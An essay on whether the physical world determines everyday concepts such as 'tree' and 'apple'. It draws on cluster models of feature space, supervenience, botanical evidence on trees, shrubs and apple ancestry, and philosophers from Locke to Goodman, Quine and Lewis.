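# Does the physical world determine concepts such as "tree" and "apple"? Clusters, boundary cases and natural abstractions

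## What does it mean for the physical world to determine a concept?

Hardly anyone disputes that oaks and pines are trees or that lavender is a shrub. A woody plant three metres tall with several stems is harder to classify. Two gardeners can agree about its height, stem count, age, wood grain and even its DNA sequence, and still disagree about whether it is a tree. Similar disagreements arise over whether a small, sour crab apple counts as an "apple", and over awkward cases of most everyday nouns. Perhaps some further fact about the plant, or about plants in general, would show that one of the gardeners is mistaken. Or perhaps the physical facts leave the question open, and the answer is up to the people who use the word.

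A concept is a mental or computational representation that a mind or a program uses to group things and to predict properties it has not observed. Someone with the concept "apple" expects a core inside a fruit she has seen only from the outside. The extension of the concept is the set of things it applies to, which here is all apples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers have also taken concepts to be abilities or abstract objects, but the dispute about trees and apples is mostly about representations. Khalidi (2024), in *Natural Kinds*, distinguishes the concept from the kind, which is the real grouping in the world that the concept may or may not match. "Tree" could therefore be a very useful concept even if no such kind exists. *A Test Suite for Concepts* offers one test of a match, in which the concept "tree" "binds to" reality when its owner can use it to recognise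 new trees and make correct predictions about them.

### Plants as points in a space

A feature space is an imagined space with one axis per measurable property, in which each object is a point. If the axes are height in metres and number of stems, and the puzzling plant has three stems, it sits at (3, 3). If we plotted every woody plant in some valley, the points might crowd together in two places (the figures are invented), one around eight metres and a single stem, the other around two metres and six stems, with few points in between. Each crowd is a cluster, a dense region surrounded by sparser ones. The puzzling plant is a boundary case because it lies between the clusters, so its membership is unclear.

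Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, popularised this picture under the name "thingspace". Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*, imagines a space with an axis for every distinct characteristic a thing can have. A robin's mass, its volume and each base of its DNA help determine its position. Robins, sparrows and pigeons form tight neighbouring clusters near the centre of the region that birds occupy, while penguins and ostriches lie further out. There need not be a list of properties that all birds and only birds share. The definition "feathered flying things" excludes penguins, but it still directs a listener to the right region, which Yudkowsky thinks is all a definition has to do. He also claims that the clusters existed in the world before people observed them and formed the category.

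His companion essay, *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace* (2008), explains why density matters. Suppose half the plants in the valley are tall and half have a single stem. If the two properties were independent, a quarter of the plants would have both. If 45 per cent have both, a single stem is evidence that a plant is tall, and a short word for the combination is useful. A word supports no such inference if the combination it names occurs no more often than chance would predict and goes with no other shared property. Khalidi's example is the class of round green things, which includes Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls, and whose members share nothing else. Yudkowsky concludes that the way to carve reality at its joints is to draw boundaries around unusually dense regions.

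All of this assumes a set of axes and, for most purposes, a measure of distance. In the bird example, Yudkowsky chooses distances to match similarity as humans perceive it, so the space reflects human psychology before any cluster appears. The choice of units also matters. In the valley, the puzzling plant is about 5.4 units from the centre of the tall cluster and 3.2 from the centre of the short one, so it looks like a shrub. If height is measured in tens of metres instead, the distances become 2.1 and 3.0, and the plant is nearer to the trees. In the comments under the second essay, a reader asked what the measure of distance in thingspace was. Yudkowsky replied that some ways of drawing boundaries need no distances, and that statisticians often rescale every axis to the same standard deviation, a trick he called ad hoc but useful. One objection was that the measure itself must still be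 chosen after rescaling. In a straight line, the point (2, 2, 2) is closer to (1, 1, 1) than (4, 1, 1) is, but the two tie if one adds up the differences axis by axis. Rescaling deals with the units, but it doesn't help decide which properties deserve an axis or what to do about redundant ones. For example, mass, volume and density can all be axes in thingspace, although any two of them fix the third.

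A mixture model puts probabilities in place of raw distances. It is a probability model in which each object first gets a cluster and then draws its features from that cluster's distribution. The numbers that describe a cluster, such as its mean, its spread and its share of all objects, are its cluster parameters. Give the tall cluster a standard deviation of three metres and one stem, and the short cluster one metre and two stems. Assume bell curves throughout (crude for stems, which come in whole numbers) and let height and stem count vary independently within each cluster. Then the probability that a plant with features $x$ belongs to the tall cluster is

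$$P(\text{tall} \mid x) = \frac{\pi_T f_T(x)}{\pi_T f_T(x) + \pi_S f_S(x)}$$

where $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the shares of the tall and short clusters, and $f_T(x)$ and $f_S(x)$ measure how common plants with features $x$ are within each. At (3, 3) the short cluster's figure is almost nine times the tall cluster's. If the valley holds equal numbers of each, the puzzling plant has about a 10 per cent chance of belonging with the trees. If the valley holds nine trees for every shrub, the chance is about 51 per cent. The plant is the same in both valleys; only its neighbours differ.

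The cluster label in such a model is a latent variable, a quantity that a modeller cannot observe directly but posits to explain what she does observe. Instruments can measure height and stem count, but not "tree". The label is useful because it explains why height and stem count are correlated across the valley but not within each cluster. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* extends this point to nearly every concept in a working model of the world, even a particular ball in plain sight, because the eye receives only light and we infer the ball from it.

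John Wentworth and David Lorell treat both the labels and the parameters as latent variables. In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (2024), they fitted a mixture model twice, from different starting points, to a standard set of about 150 iris flowers with four measurements each. The two runs grouped the flowers in largely the same way: given the labels from one run, about 0.22 bits of uncertainty remained about the labels from the other, out of roughly 1.57. But both runs used the same four measurements, and Wentworth and Lorell concede that a proper account would also have to explain how two minds come to use the same axes.

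### Four things that "determined" can mean

Someone who holds that the physical world fully determines the concept "tree" could have any of these claims in mind:

1. Application: once speakers have fixed what "tree" means, physical facts settle where the word applies.
2. Categories: physical facts single out which categories exist, so that sorting woody plants into trees and shrubs is right and some rival sorting is wrong.
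3. Parameters: physical facts fix the numbers that describe each category, such as the average height of trees and the spread around it.
4. Membership: physical facts fix, for every object, whether it belongs, and the three-metre plant is no exception.

The claim about application is the most modest, and it relies on a relation philosophers call supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another when there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* treats determination as the same relation stated in the other direction, so if A supervenes on B, then B determines A. It illustrates this with a story from the philosopher Paul Teller about watches that come off an assembly line in exactly the same state. If one keeps good time, they all do. Supervenience requires that physically identical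 watches could not differ in how well they keep time, which is a stronger condition than that no two ever have.

For trees, the claim is that two plants alike in every physical respect cannot differ in whether "tree" applies to them. Which respects count depends on the meaning of the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy must share the original's shape, weight and arrangement of colours, but El Greco did not paint it and it will fetch less at auction. Similarly, a molecule-for-molecule copy of an apple is an apple if the word means a fruit with a certain structure and taste. If the word also requires that the fruit grew on a plant of a certain ancestry, the copy is not an apple, and the physical facts that determine whether the word applies must include history. In the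 valley model, they must also include the plant's neighbours, because two identical plants got different probabilities when their neighbours differed.

The claim about application can hold even for a worthless category, because supervenience alone is easy to satisfy. To take another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, being a haircut or a halibut supervenes on being a haircut and being a halibut. Similarly, the class of plants with an odd number of leaves supervenes on physical facts as securely as any class a botanist would take seriously. Supervenience also doesn't guarantee that similar things are treated similarly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines two people who differ only in that one is wearing aftershave. The common "strong" definition of supervenience would allow one of them to be conscious and the other not. By the same reasoning, two plants could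 differ by one leaf and only one of them be a tree, without violating supervenience. Some philosophers add that supervenience is only a pattern in which properties vary together. The pattern may be a sign that one thing determines another, but it is not the determination itself. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience*, many of these philosophers now prefer to speak of "grounding".

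A person can accept some of the four claims and reject others. Suppose a forester in the valley announces that, for her purposes, a tree is any woody plant more than four metres tall. Physical facts now settle whether her word applies to each plant, including the puzzling one, which is too short. (A plant almost exactly four metres tall would still be hard to classify.) But nothing in the valley required her to choose four metres. She can accept the claims about application and membership for her own word while rejecting the claim that physical facts single out the categories.

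Her neighbour, an ecologist, might hold the reverse. She thinks the two clusters of points are real and that anyone who failed to notice them would be missing something about the valley, but she sees no reason why a plant in the sparse region must belong to one cluster or the other. She accepts the claim about categories and rejects the one about membership. She may also accept the claim about parameters, since a mixture model can have exact means, spreads and shares and still give a particular plant a 51 per cent probability of belonging to one cluster. Or she may doubt that claim too, because to compute an average height she has to decide whether the population is this valley or the whole planet, and whether it includes seedlings, and she may not think physical facts settle those choices.

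The claim that the physical world determines categories can also be read in a way that makes it almost trivially true. Speakers, their brains and their dictionaries are physical, so a physicalist will expect any two possible worlds that match in every physical detail to match in their meanings and categories too. Philosophers call this relation global supervenience because it compares whole worlds rather than single objects. Someone who thinks people invented the category "tree" for their own convenience can agree, because the inventing was a physical event. The claim is controversial only if it is taken to mean that categories are determined by facts about plants and the rest of nature, excluding the people who classify them.

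### What the main positions say about each claim

A map is a representation, such as a gardener's concept of a tree, and the territory is what it represents, here the plants themselves. Since the map is smaller and simpler than the territory, a blur or a sharp line on the map may have no counterpart in the territory.

Realists about categories think that some of our categories match divisions in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) describes a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the world and not the interests of those who classify. Weak realism holds only that there are such natural ways of sorting things. Strong realism adds that the kinds are entities in addition to their members, which none of the four claims requires. A realist about trees accepts the claim about application and the claim that nature singles out the category,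 and will normally think its parameters can be measured. Realists disagree about membership. Some require that one kind never shade smoothly into another. Chemical elements meet this requirement, since chlorine has seventeen protons, argon has eighteen, and no atom has a number in between. Anyone who requires this of all kinds, and finds an unbroken series of plants from shrub to tree, has to conclude that "tree" does not name a natural kind. Khalidi favours a looser account, in which members of a kind share a cluster of properties but each member need not have all of them. On that account, a realist can leave it undecided whether the three-metre plant is a tree.

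Conventionalists hold that people draw the lines between categories. Most can accept the claim about application, that once a community has settled on a use for "tree", physical facts determine which plants are trees. The most radical reject even this, because they regard scientific facts themselves as products of convention. All conventionalists reject the claim that physical facts single out the categories people use, but for different reasons. Weak conventionalists doubt that science can find nature's divisions, if there are any. Locke comes close to this view. On the reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he expected gaps between genuine species, saw only smooth gradations between the ones people name, and attributed the names to convention. Strong conventionalists deny that there are any divisions to find. On either view, the average height of a tree can be a good measurement,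 but it describes a group that people put together, and where the convention doesn't settle whether a plant belongs to that group, someone has to decide.

The philosopher John Dupré holds a middle view, which he calls promiscuous realism. He thinks the world contains many real groupings that cut across one another, and that people's interests select among them. A florist counts calla lilies and canna lilies as lilies, while a botanist places them outside the genus *Lilium*, and Dupré regards both ways of sorting as legitimate. On this view, physical facts settle what counts as a tree within a given scheme, but they support several schemes and don't determine which one to use. Each scheme has its own parameters and its own members, so a forester and a botanist could give different answers about the three-metre plant and both be right. Because Dupré does not require clean gaps between kinds,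 the plant could also remain a boundary case within either scheme.

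## How sharply does nature separate trees and apples from other things?

Woody plants in real valleys may not form two neat clusters, as they do in the invented one. Botanists can look for clusters by comparing plants' ancestry or their form, including height, stems and wood. The two methods give very different results for trees.

### Trees on the family tree of plants

Biologists call a group a clade if it consists of an ancestor and all its descendants. Birds form a clade, but trees do not. Trees are polyphyletic, which means they come from many separate lineages, with plants that are not trees between them. In *There's no such thing as a tree (phylogenetically)*, the pseudonymous blogger eukaryote (2021) points out that a mulberry tree is more closely related to a nettle or a strawberry than to a maple tree.

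Maples and mulberries are both trees, but mulberries are more closely related to nettles and strawberries than to maples. Two simple histories could explain this. The last common ancestor of maples and mulberries may not have been a tree, in which case the two lineages became trees separately. Or it may have been a tree, and mulberries have been trees ever since. In that case, the ancestor that mulberries share with nettles and strawberries was also a tree, and nettles and strawberries each descend from trees that became herbs. More complicated histories are also possible, in which a lineage loses the tree form and regains it. Similarly, an apple tree is more closely related to a strawberry plant than to an oak. One of the essay's readers gave the example of *Dendrosicyos socotranus*, which has cucumber-like leaves and is the only member of the cucumber family that grows like a tree.

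Plants have gained and lost wood many times. Among the native plants of the Canary Islands alone, wood evolved independently at least 38 times, according to eukaryote's essay. Typically, a plant reaches a fairly bare island and some of its descendants become treelike. This is easier than it sounds because every tree starts life as something like a herb. A seedling oak is soft and lengthens from its tip, which botanists call primary growth. Later it thickens through secondary growth, which in woody plants lays down wood and bark. The genes that herbs use for primary growth resemble those that woody plants use for secondary growth, so a lineage can become woody by using existing genes differently. Andrew Groover, whom the essay quotes, thought it would be "folly" to look for genes that poplars have and the herb *Arabidopsis* lacks.

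An experiment on *Arabidopsis*, a small cress that laboratories use as a model plant, supports him. Researchers disabled two genes that control flowering and adjusted the light to imitate summer, and the cress grew a woody stem, which the species never otherwise has. The same genes help regulate the cycle in which the plant flowers and dies within a year, so disabling them gave the cress two properties of trees, wood and a longer life, though it was still very different from an oak.

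Woody plants may evolve into herbs even more easily, since they only have to stop developing before secondary growth begins. Botanists think the earliest flowering plants were woody, which would make many familiar herbs the descendants of woody plants. A reader of the essay suggested that if herbs carry a dormant ability to make wood, each of the 38 origins in the Canary Islands could be a mutation switching it back on. That would make them weaker evidence that evolution keeps inventing wood from nothing. Trees would still not be a clade, because herbs would still fall between them on the evolutionary tree.

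The word "tree" can still be useful, and eukaryote would find it obnoxious to insist that "wood" is not a comprehensible category. The essay calls a tree a "strategy", meaning a way of living that unrelated plants have adopted. In feature space, a mulberry is close to a nettle on the axes for ancestry and close to a maple on the axes for height and wood. So if trees form a cluster at all, it must be based on their form rather than their ancestry.

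### Where definitions draw the line

Scientists who study plant form have to decide which plants to call trees. In *Why Be a Shrub?*, Götmark, Götmark and Jensen (2016) use "tree" for a tall perennial that supports itself on one woody stem, and "shrub" for a short perennial that supports itself on several, which separate at or just above ground level. They do not give a minimum height for a tree, and they acknowledge exceptions. Some hazels that they count as shrubs grow to about ten metres, and a birch that normally has one trunk can end up with several if an animal browses it when young.

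Organisations that count trees need a firmer definition. The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO), which compiles global forest statistics, counts a woody perennial as a tree if it has a single main stem and a more or less definite crown. It allows several stems if the plant has regrown from a cut stump. Its definition of a forest adds a height requirement: the trees must be taller than five metres or able to reach that height on the site. GlobalTreeSearch, a database of the world's tree species, includes woody plants that usually have one stem and grow to at least two metres. If a plant has several stems, at least one must be upright and five centimetres thick at breast height.

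Other thresholds are stricter. Castorena, Rosell and Olson (2015), in *Trubs, but no trianas*, describe a common definition that requires a single stem, little branched from the base and more than ten centimetres thick at breast height. They think this definition is sensible for a forester who wants to know whether there is wood to harvest, but not as a description of how plants are built. McGlone, Richardson and Jordan (2023) used a minimum height of six metres when they counted 215 tree species in New Zealand.

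The gardeners' three-metre plant, with its three stems, is unlikely to count as a tree under most of these rules. It has no single main stem, so the FAO's definition excludes it unless the stems regrew after someone cut it down. The foresters' definition also excludes it. It is too short for the New Zealand list unless its species grows taller elsewhere. GlobalTreeSearch would include it only if its thickest upright stem is at least five centimetres in diameter.

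If trees must be woody, whether palms count depends on what "woody" means. A palm trunk does not grow by the secondary growth that makes wood in an oak, so a botanist who reads "woody" strictly could exclude every palm. The FAO includes palms and bamboos if they meet its other criteria. Readers of eukaryote also disagreed about this. One held that no monocot (the large group that contains palms, grasses and bananas) is woody in the botanical sense. Another replied that palms are certainly trees to a landscaper, and that people make floors and cutting boards out of bamboo. Any definition that requires wood excludes bananas. Some reach twelve metres, far taller than many plants on any list of trees, but their stems are soft and die back after fruiting.

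Saplings and bonsai raise the separate question of whether a definition describes an individual plant or its species. A knee-high oak fails any test of present size. But GlobalTreeSearch lists species, and a species qualifies by the height its members can reach, so an oak is a tree from the day it germinates. The same is true of a forty-centimetre bonsai pine, which might have grown to twenty metres if nobody had pruned its roots and shoots. The FAO's definition of a tree clearly wasn't written with bonsai in mind, but read literally it includes the bonsai even as an individual, because the plant has a woody main stem and a definite crown and the definition gives no minimum height.

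A plant's site can stunt it, much as a bonsai grower does. The whitebark pine, a species of high mountains in western North America, grows upright on sheltered slopes to the height of a house or more. Near the upper limit of tree growth, wind and blown ice kill its exposed shoots, and it spreads into a tangled mat low enough in places to step over. A definition based on the species' maximum height makes every whitebark pine a tree, including the mats. If the definition applies to individuals, the species includes both trees and shrubs, and plants on the slopes in between have intermediate shapes. Götmark and colleagues note that a single species may exist in both forms, and that willows, oaks, camellias, acacias and junipers are all genera (groups of closely related species) that include both trees and shrubs.

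### Is there a gap between shrubs and trees?

A definition can draw a sharp line through a continuous range, so the thresholds don't show whether plants of intermediate form are scarce. *Why trees and shrubs but rarely trubs?* (Scheffer, Vergnon and colleagues, 2014) used a global database of plant traits to compare the maximum heights of woody species. It found that remarkably few species have intermediate maximum heights, of about eight to ten metres, and called these rare plants "trubs".

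They offered two speculative explanations. Intermediate height might be a poor design. Or landscapes might tend to become either open or forested, and each state favours a different kind of plant. In open country, a shrub gets enough light without growing a tall trunk. Under a closed canopy, taller neighbours shade a plant that stops at nine metres, so competition makes trees grow far taller than they would otherwise need to. On the second explanation, few species stop at nine metres because few places favour that height.

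If the gap is real, it is surprisingly high, because the thresholds of two, five and six metres all fall below it, among the plants that Scheffer's team would regard as shrubs. The gardeners' three-metre plant would also be well inside the shrub cluster, assuming that its species never grows much taller, so its height would not make it a boundary case.

McGlone, Richardson and colleagues (2015), in *Is there a 'suboptimal' woody species height?*, disputed that the gap exists. They looked at regional floras, which aim to list every species in an area, and found no sign of two peaks in the heights of woody species. They called the claimed shortage at eight to ten metres incorrect, and pointed out that global trait databases contain too few shrubs and too much forest. A biased sample can create a dip between two peaks, but only if it covers the middle heights worse than the heights on either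 side. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region has 100 low, 100 middling and 100 tall woody species, and that a database includes 50, 20 and 90 of these respectively. The database will have two peaks, although the region has none. Leaving out shrubs evenly would only lower the first peak.

Scheffer, Vergnon and colleagues (2015) answered this criticism and a similar one by Qian and Ricklefs in *The mystery of missing trubs revisited*, which still calls the trubs missing in its title. The regional floras seem to be better evidence, because a flora is meant to be complete, while a trait database contains whatever its contributors happened to measure. But a pattern that appears across the globe could still be absent from one region's flora, so the result is not quite conclusive.

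Even if Scheffer's team is right, the gap they found is in a list of species, where each species is one point at its maximum height. A common oak and a rare one count equally. A plot of individual plants might not show the same gap, because every thirty-metre tree was once nine metres tall, and a young forest could be full of nine-metre plants. Contributors to the database also disagreed about some of the labels. According to a passage that Götmark and colleagues quote from the original paper, 9.2 per cent of the tree species had also been recorded as shrubs by some contributors.

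The number of stems separates shrubs from trees no more cleanly. In a study of 23 woody species in the South African savanna, cited by Götmark and colleagues, shrubs averaged 13 stems and trees 2.2. Species classed as "shrubs sometimes small trees" averaged 3.6. The averages for shrubs and trees are far apart, but some species fall between them, and even the trees average more than the single stem in the textbook definition.

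Castorena and colleagues instead measured how plants are built. They worked on an old lava field in the Valley of Mexico that has an unusual mixture of trees, shrubs, cacti, herbs and climbers. They cut 1,216 straight pieces of stem from 50 species. They recorded each piece's diameter and the distance from its base to the tip of the branch, then bent it in a machine to measure its stiffness. Each piece is therefore a point in a feature space with three axes. If "tree" and "shrub" name distinct ways of building a stem, the points should fall into separate clusters.

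The plants that hold themselves up formed a single group. Their length increased with diameter in the same way whether the regional flora listed the species as a tree, a shrub or a herb. Based on the fitted line, a stem one centimetre thick is typically about 107 centimetres long in trees, 74 in shrubs and 126 in herbs, with overlapping margins of error. Stiffness didn't separate the groups either. The team concluded that there were many trubs.

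The same measurements did show a gap elsewhere, between self-supporting plants and climbers such as lianas, which are woody vines. When stem diameter doubles, length increases about 2.3 times in self-supporting plants and about 3.3 times in climbers. The two groups have similar proportions when their stems are thin but diverge as the stems thicken, and almost no thick stems have intermediate proportions. The team attributes this gap to natural selection. A self-supporting plant with an overly slender stem would probably buckle, while a climber that grew stiffer stems would lose out to climbers with longer, more flexible ones. The team calls the missing intermediates "trianas" and thinks plants could grow that way but would do badly.

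The study is better evidence that trianas are missing than that trubs are abundant. Its testing machine could only take branches less than five centimetres thick, so the team sampled the outer parts of trees and never measured a main trunk. The tip of an oak branch might be built just like the tip of a hazel branch even if very few species stopped growing at nine metres. The study also covered only one site, chosen for its variety. The title of another 2015 paper, Larjavaara's *Trees and shrubs differ biomechanically*, states the opposite view. On balance, trees and shrubs look like two ends of a range, with plenty of plants in the middle, though perhaps fewer species.

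### The apple as a species, a fruit and an object in a bowl

"Apple" is ambiguous in a way that "tree" is not. It can mean a species of plant, a type of fruit or one particular fruit, and these have different boundaries.

The domestic apple, *Malus domestica*, descends mainly from *Malus sieversii*, a wild apple that still grows in the mountains of Central Asia. As people carried apples west along the trade routes, the trees crossed with other wild species, above all the European crab apple, *Malus sylvestris*. In 2012 Amandine Cornille and colleagues compared genetic markers in 839 samples of five apple species, collected from China to Spain. They found so much European ancestry in the domestic apple that it is now genetically closer to the European crab than to *Malus sieversii*. Genes had also flowed from orchards into wild crab apples. In 2017 Naibin Duan and colleagues sequenced the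 genomes of 117 varied apple plants and reached a similar conclusion, that the domestic apple originated in Kazakhstan and later mixed heavily with the European crab.

Geneticists can therefore tell wild and domestic populations apart, but some individual plants fall between them. An apple tree in a European hedgerow might be a pure wild crab, a domestic apple grown from a discarded core, or a cross between the two. The most informative way to classify it may be to give the percentage of its ancestry that is domestic. The category "apple" has blurred edges because apple species are close relatives that never stopped interbreeding, while "tree" has them because unrelated plants converged on the same form.

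Gardeners usually call a variety a crab apple if its ripe fruit is no more than two inches (about five centimetres) across, and an apple if the fruit is larger. This line does not follow the genetic one. Some wild trees of *Malus sieversii* bear fruit well over the limit, and Duan and colleagues found evidence that apples grew larger in two stages, the first before domestication. Some old domestic varieties, such as "Lady", have fruit close to the limit. Two inches is a convenient round number. Fruit sizes in the genus range from Siberian crabs no bigger than a pea to cooking apples larger than a fist, and breeders have filled in the middle by crossing large-fruited trees with small-fruited ones.

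The convention applies to a variety's normal ripe fruit, so a small, unripe Gala is not a crab apple. A single fruit can also be genetically mixed, because its flesh grows from the tissue of the tree that bears it and only its seeds carry genes from the pollen. Commercial growers often plant crab apples among their other trees to supply pollen. A Gala pollinated this way is an ordinary Gala with half-crab seeds, and people would still call it an apple. A tree grown from one of those seeds would be a good candidate for a boundary case.

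As a type of fruit, the apple has much clearer boundaries. Most of its flesh develops from tissue around the flower's ovary, and only the core comes from the ovary itself. Some botanists therefore call it a false fruit, and eukaryote says it is not truly a botanical fruit. One reader objected that flowering plants produce fruit by definition, and that acorns and the winged seeds of maples are fruits too. Whatever the right label, apples and pears inherited their shared structure from a common ancestor. Oranges are built differently and became fleshy independently.

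Apples and oranges differ in ancestry, anatomy and taste, and no orchard contains a series of intermediates between them. This gap is wider than any found between trees and shrubs. The best evidence for a gap between trees and shrubs comes from the maximum heights of species, but stem measurements show a gradient. The gap between thick climbers and self-supporting plants is also fairly clear, but it closes as the stems get thinner. Crab apples and eating apples lie on a gradient in both fruit diameter and ancestry, and a tree's position on one scale does not determine its position on the other.

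## Are categories found in nature or made by people who classify?

Mulberries and maples look alike because of how plants live and grow, whereas gardeners chose the two-inch limit that separates apples from crab apples. Most everyday categories seem to depend on both nature and human choice, and philosophers disagree about how much each contributes.

### Locke's two essences

John Locke thought that categories are made mostly by the people who classify. In *Of the Names of Substances*, a chapter of *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1689), he distinguishes the real essence of a sort of thing from its nominal essence. The real essence of gold is the hidden constitution of its parts, which produces its colour, weight and all its other properties. The nominal essence is the idea that speakers attach to the word, such as a heavy yellow body that a smith can hammer and melt.

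Locke argues that people sort things by nominal essences because they don't know the real ones. They know as little about the inner workings of a plant as a countryman knows about those of the great clock at Strasbourg, when he can only watch the hand and hear it strike. Even if philosophers discovered the real essences, the names would not be based on them, because ordinary people coined the names from appearances long before there was any science. Locke also argues that people's ideas of things are not copied from nature, because they would then be the same in everyone. A child's idea of gold may be only a shining yellow, while other people add weight and malleability.

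Locke thought that people could not group things however they liked, because words for real things have to follow qualities that occur together if anyone is to understand them. Nobody, for example, joins the voice of a sheep to the shape of a horse. Nature makes things alike, and people decide where one sort ends and the next begins. Locke says they classify plants mainly by shape, which is a fair description of how gardeners use "tree". In one of his examples, an Englishman raised in Jamaica, who has never heard of ice, finds the water in his basin frozen one winter morning. He calls it hardened water and does not consider it a new species. Someone who had never heard the word "shrub" might similarly call a hazel a small tree, and it is hard to say what mistake they would be making.

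The argument from ignorance is now weaker for some substances. Chemists know that gold is the element with 79 protons in each nucleus, and they would not count a yellow, malleable metal as gold if it lacked this structure. In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam built a theory of names around such cases. On their theory, when someone points at a sample and names it, the name applies to whatever shares the sample's underlying nature, even if nobody yet knows what that nature is. Clarke (2025), in *Kind concepts as idealised models*, compares this act of naming to a baptism.

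Suppose someone had introduced the word "tree" by pointing at an oak and a pine, to name whatever kind they share. The two have a common ancestor, but nettles also descend from it. Both thicken by secondary growth, but so do hazels and lavender. Neither shared ancestry nor secondary growth comes close to picking out the plants we call trees. Introducing "apple" this way would work better, because the fruits in a bowl share a recent ancestry and an anatomy, although pointing at them would not settle whether the word also covers crab apples.

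Speakers may not defer to science in this way when they use many everyday words. In *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, the psychologist Hampton (2024) distinguishes three things that a concept can be based on: physical reality, the conventions of a community, and one person's own experience. He thinks that most ordinary nouns are based on convention, and that even names of living things often have a loose everyday meaning that speakers use without consulting biologists. Convention also plays a part in science. In 2006, for example, astronomers voted to adopt a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto.

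### Why "green" and not "grue"?

Locke's account of categories relies on similarities that exist in nature. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that these similarities determine very little about how to classify things until somebody specifies which ones are relevant.

Goodman invented the word "grue", which he defined using a future date *t*, such as 1 January 2050. A thing is grue if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. A thing doesn't have to change colour at *t* to be grue. A green emerald that a miner examined last year is grue, and so is a blue sapphire that stays unseen in the ground until 2060.

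Every emerald that anyone has examined so far has been green, so by definition every one has also been grue. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, $R$ the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue, and $E$ the evidence that every emerald examined to date was green. Both hypotheses imply the evidence, so $P(E \mid G) = P(E \mid R) = 1$, and Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(G \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(E \mid R)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(R)}$$

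The green emeralds observed so far don't change the odds between "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", where "grue" means green if first observed before 2050 and blue otherwise. Another million green emeralds observed before 2050 wouldn't change them either. Yet the first new emerald observed in 2050 should be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

Whether the definition of a color word mentions a date depends on which words the speaker starts with. Goodman used this to answer the objection that "grue" mentions a date and "green" does not. He added a second word, "bleen", for things that are examined before *t* and are blue, or are not examined before *t* and are green. A speaker brought up on "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise, so her definition of "green" would mention a date.

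A category like "grue" can also be made for fruit. Let an "orapple" be an apple that someone cuts open before 2050, or an orange that nobody cuts open before then. Every orapple cut so far has had an apple's core. The record of past cuts does not explain why nobody concludes that the oranges first cut in 2050 will have one too. Plotting the fruit in a feature space does not explain it either, because someone has to choose the axes. *Inductive Kinds*, an unpublished paper by the philosopher John Pollock, describes a mind that starts a new category whenever it notices a cluster in a space of qualities. But the paper admits only "projectible" properties to that space, meaning those that people can safely carry over from observed cases to new ones, which excludes "grue" before any cluster appears.

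Goodman's own solution was that "green" is projectible because people have used it, or equivalent words, for predictions many times before, while "grue" has no such record. On this view, good categories depend a great deal on linguistic habit.

W. V. Quine's *Natural Kinds* (1969) connects Goodman's puzzle with an older one from Carl Hempel. A black raven tends to confirm that all ravens are black. That law is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green leaf, which is neither black nor a raven, ought to confirm it too. Quine argues that induction works only on kinds, and that ravens and green things form kinds while non-ravens and grue things do not. People are born with a sense of which things are similar. Natural selection made this sense fairly reliable, since animals that generalised wrongly tended to die before they could breed. Science later corrects it.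 For example, zoologists group the marsupial mouse with the kangaroo because of its ancestry, although it looks more like an ordinary mouse.

An obvious objection is that natural selection has tested this sense of similarity only on the past, when "green" and "grue" applied to the same things, so its success so far cannot support one over the other. Quine used science to explain why people expect green emeralds. He did not claim that this explanation justified induction, and he did not think that philosophy had a firmer basis than science.

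By Quine's standard, "apple" is an excellent category. From one apple, a cook can predict that the next will have a core and flesh that browns, and a geneticist can predict most of its DNA. Knowing about an oak supports fewer predictions about a pine, such as that it will have a woody trunk, live a long time and cast shade. Koslicki (2008), in *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms*, also gives weight to the role of kinds in laws of nature and causal explanations. "Tree" does less well by that measure than a broader category. The stem proportions that Castorena and colleagues measured held for self-supporting plants in general, so any law behind them covers shrubs and herbs too.

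### Does Lewis's naturalness reach as far as trees?

David Lewis looked for the difference between green and grue in the world itself. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), he holds that every class of things, however miscellaneous, has a corresponding property. Being grue is therefore a property, and so is being either an apple or a halibut. Only a small minority of properties are perfectly natural. These account for the real resemblances between things and for their causal powers, and Lewis expected physics to discover them. Mass and charge are likely examples. Other properties are more natural the shorter their definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones. Green is more natural than grue because the definition of "green", though complicated, is shorter than that of "grue", which combines the definitions of green and blue with a date.

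Lewis also used naturalness to explain how words get their meanings. Speakers have applied "tree" to a finite number of plants, but infinitely many classes fit those uses. One contains every plant anyone has called a tree, plus every uncaught halibut. Lewis held that a good interpretation of a language must fit what its speakers say and do and, as far as possible, assign natural properties to their words. Philosophers now call this idea reference magnetism because it treats natural properties as if they attracted words.

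Lewis's idea that words tend to refer to more natural classes may not help much with "tree". On his theory, a class is more natural if it has a shorter definition in terms of basic properties such as charge and mass. Such a definition of "tree" would have to go through atoms, molecules and cells before it reached wood, and oak wood and pine wood contain different types of cell. Nobody could write it down, and it might not even be finite if it had to list every arrangement of particles that would make a tree. Naturalness may still rule out the class of all trees plus a halibut, whose definition seems to need everything that "tree" needs and more. But it can't settle the cases gardeners disagree about. "Woody plant over four metres" and "woody plant over five metres" need definitions of the same length, so they are equally natural. The choice between them depends on how people use the word,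 and where usage doesn't settle it, Lewis's theory doesn't either.

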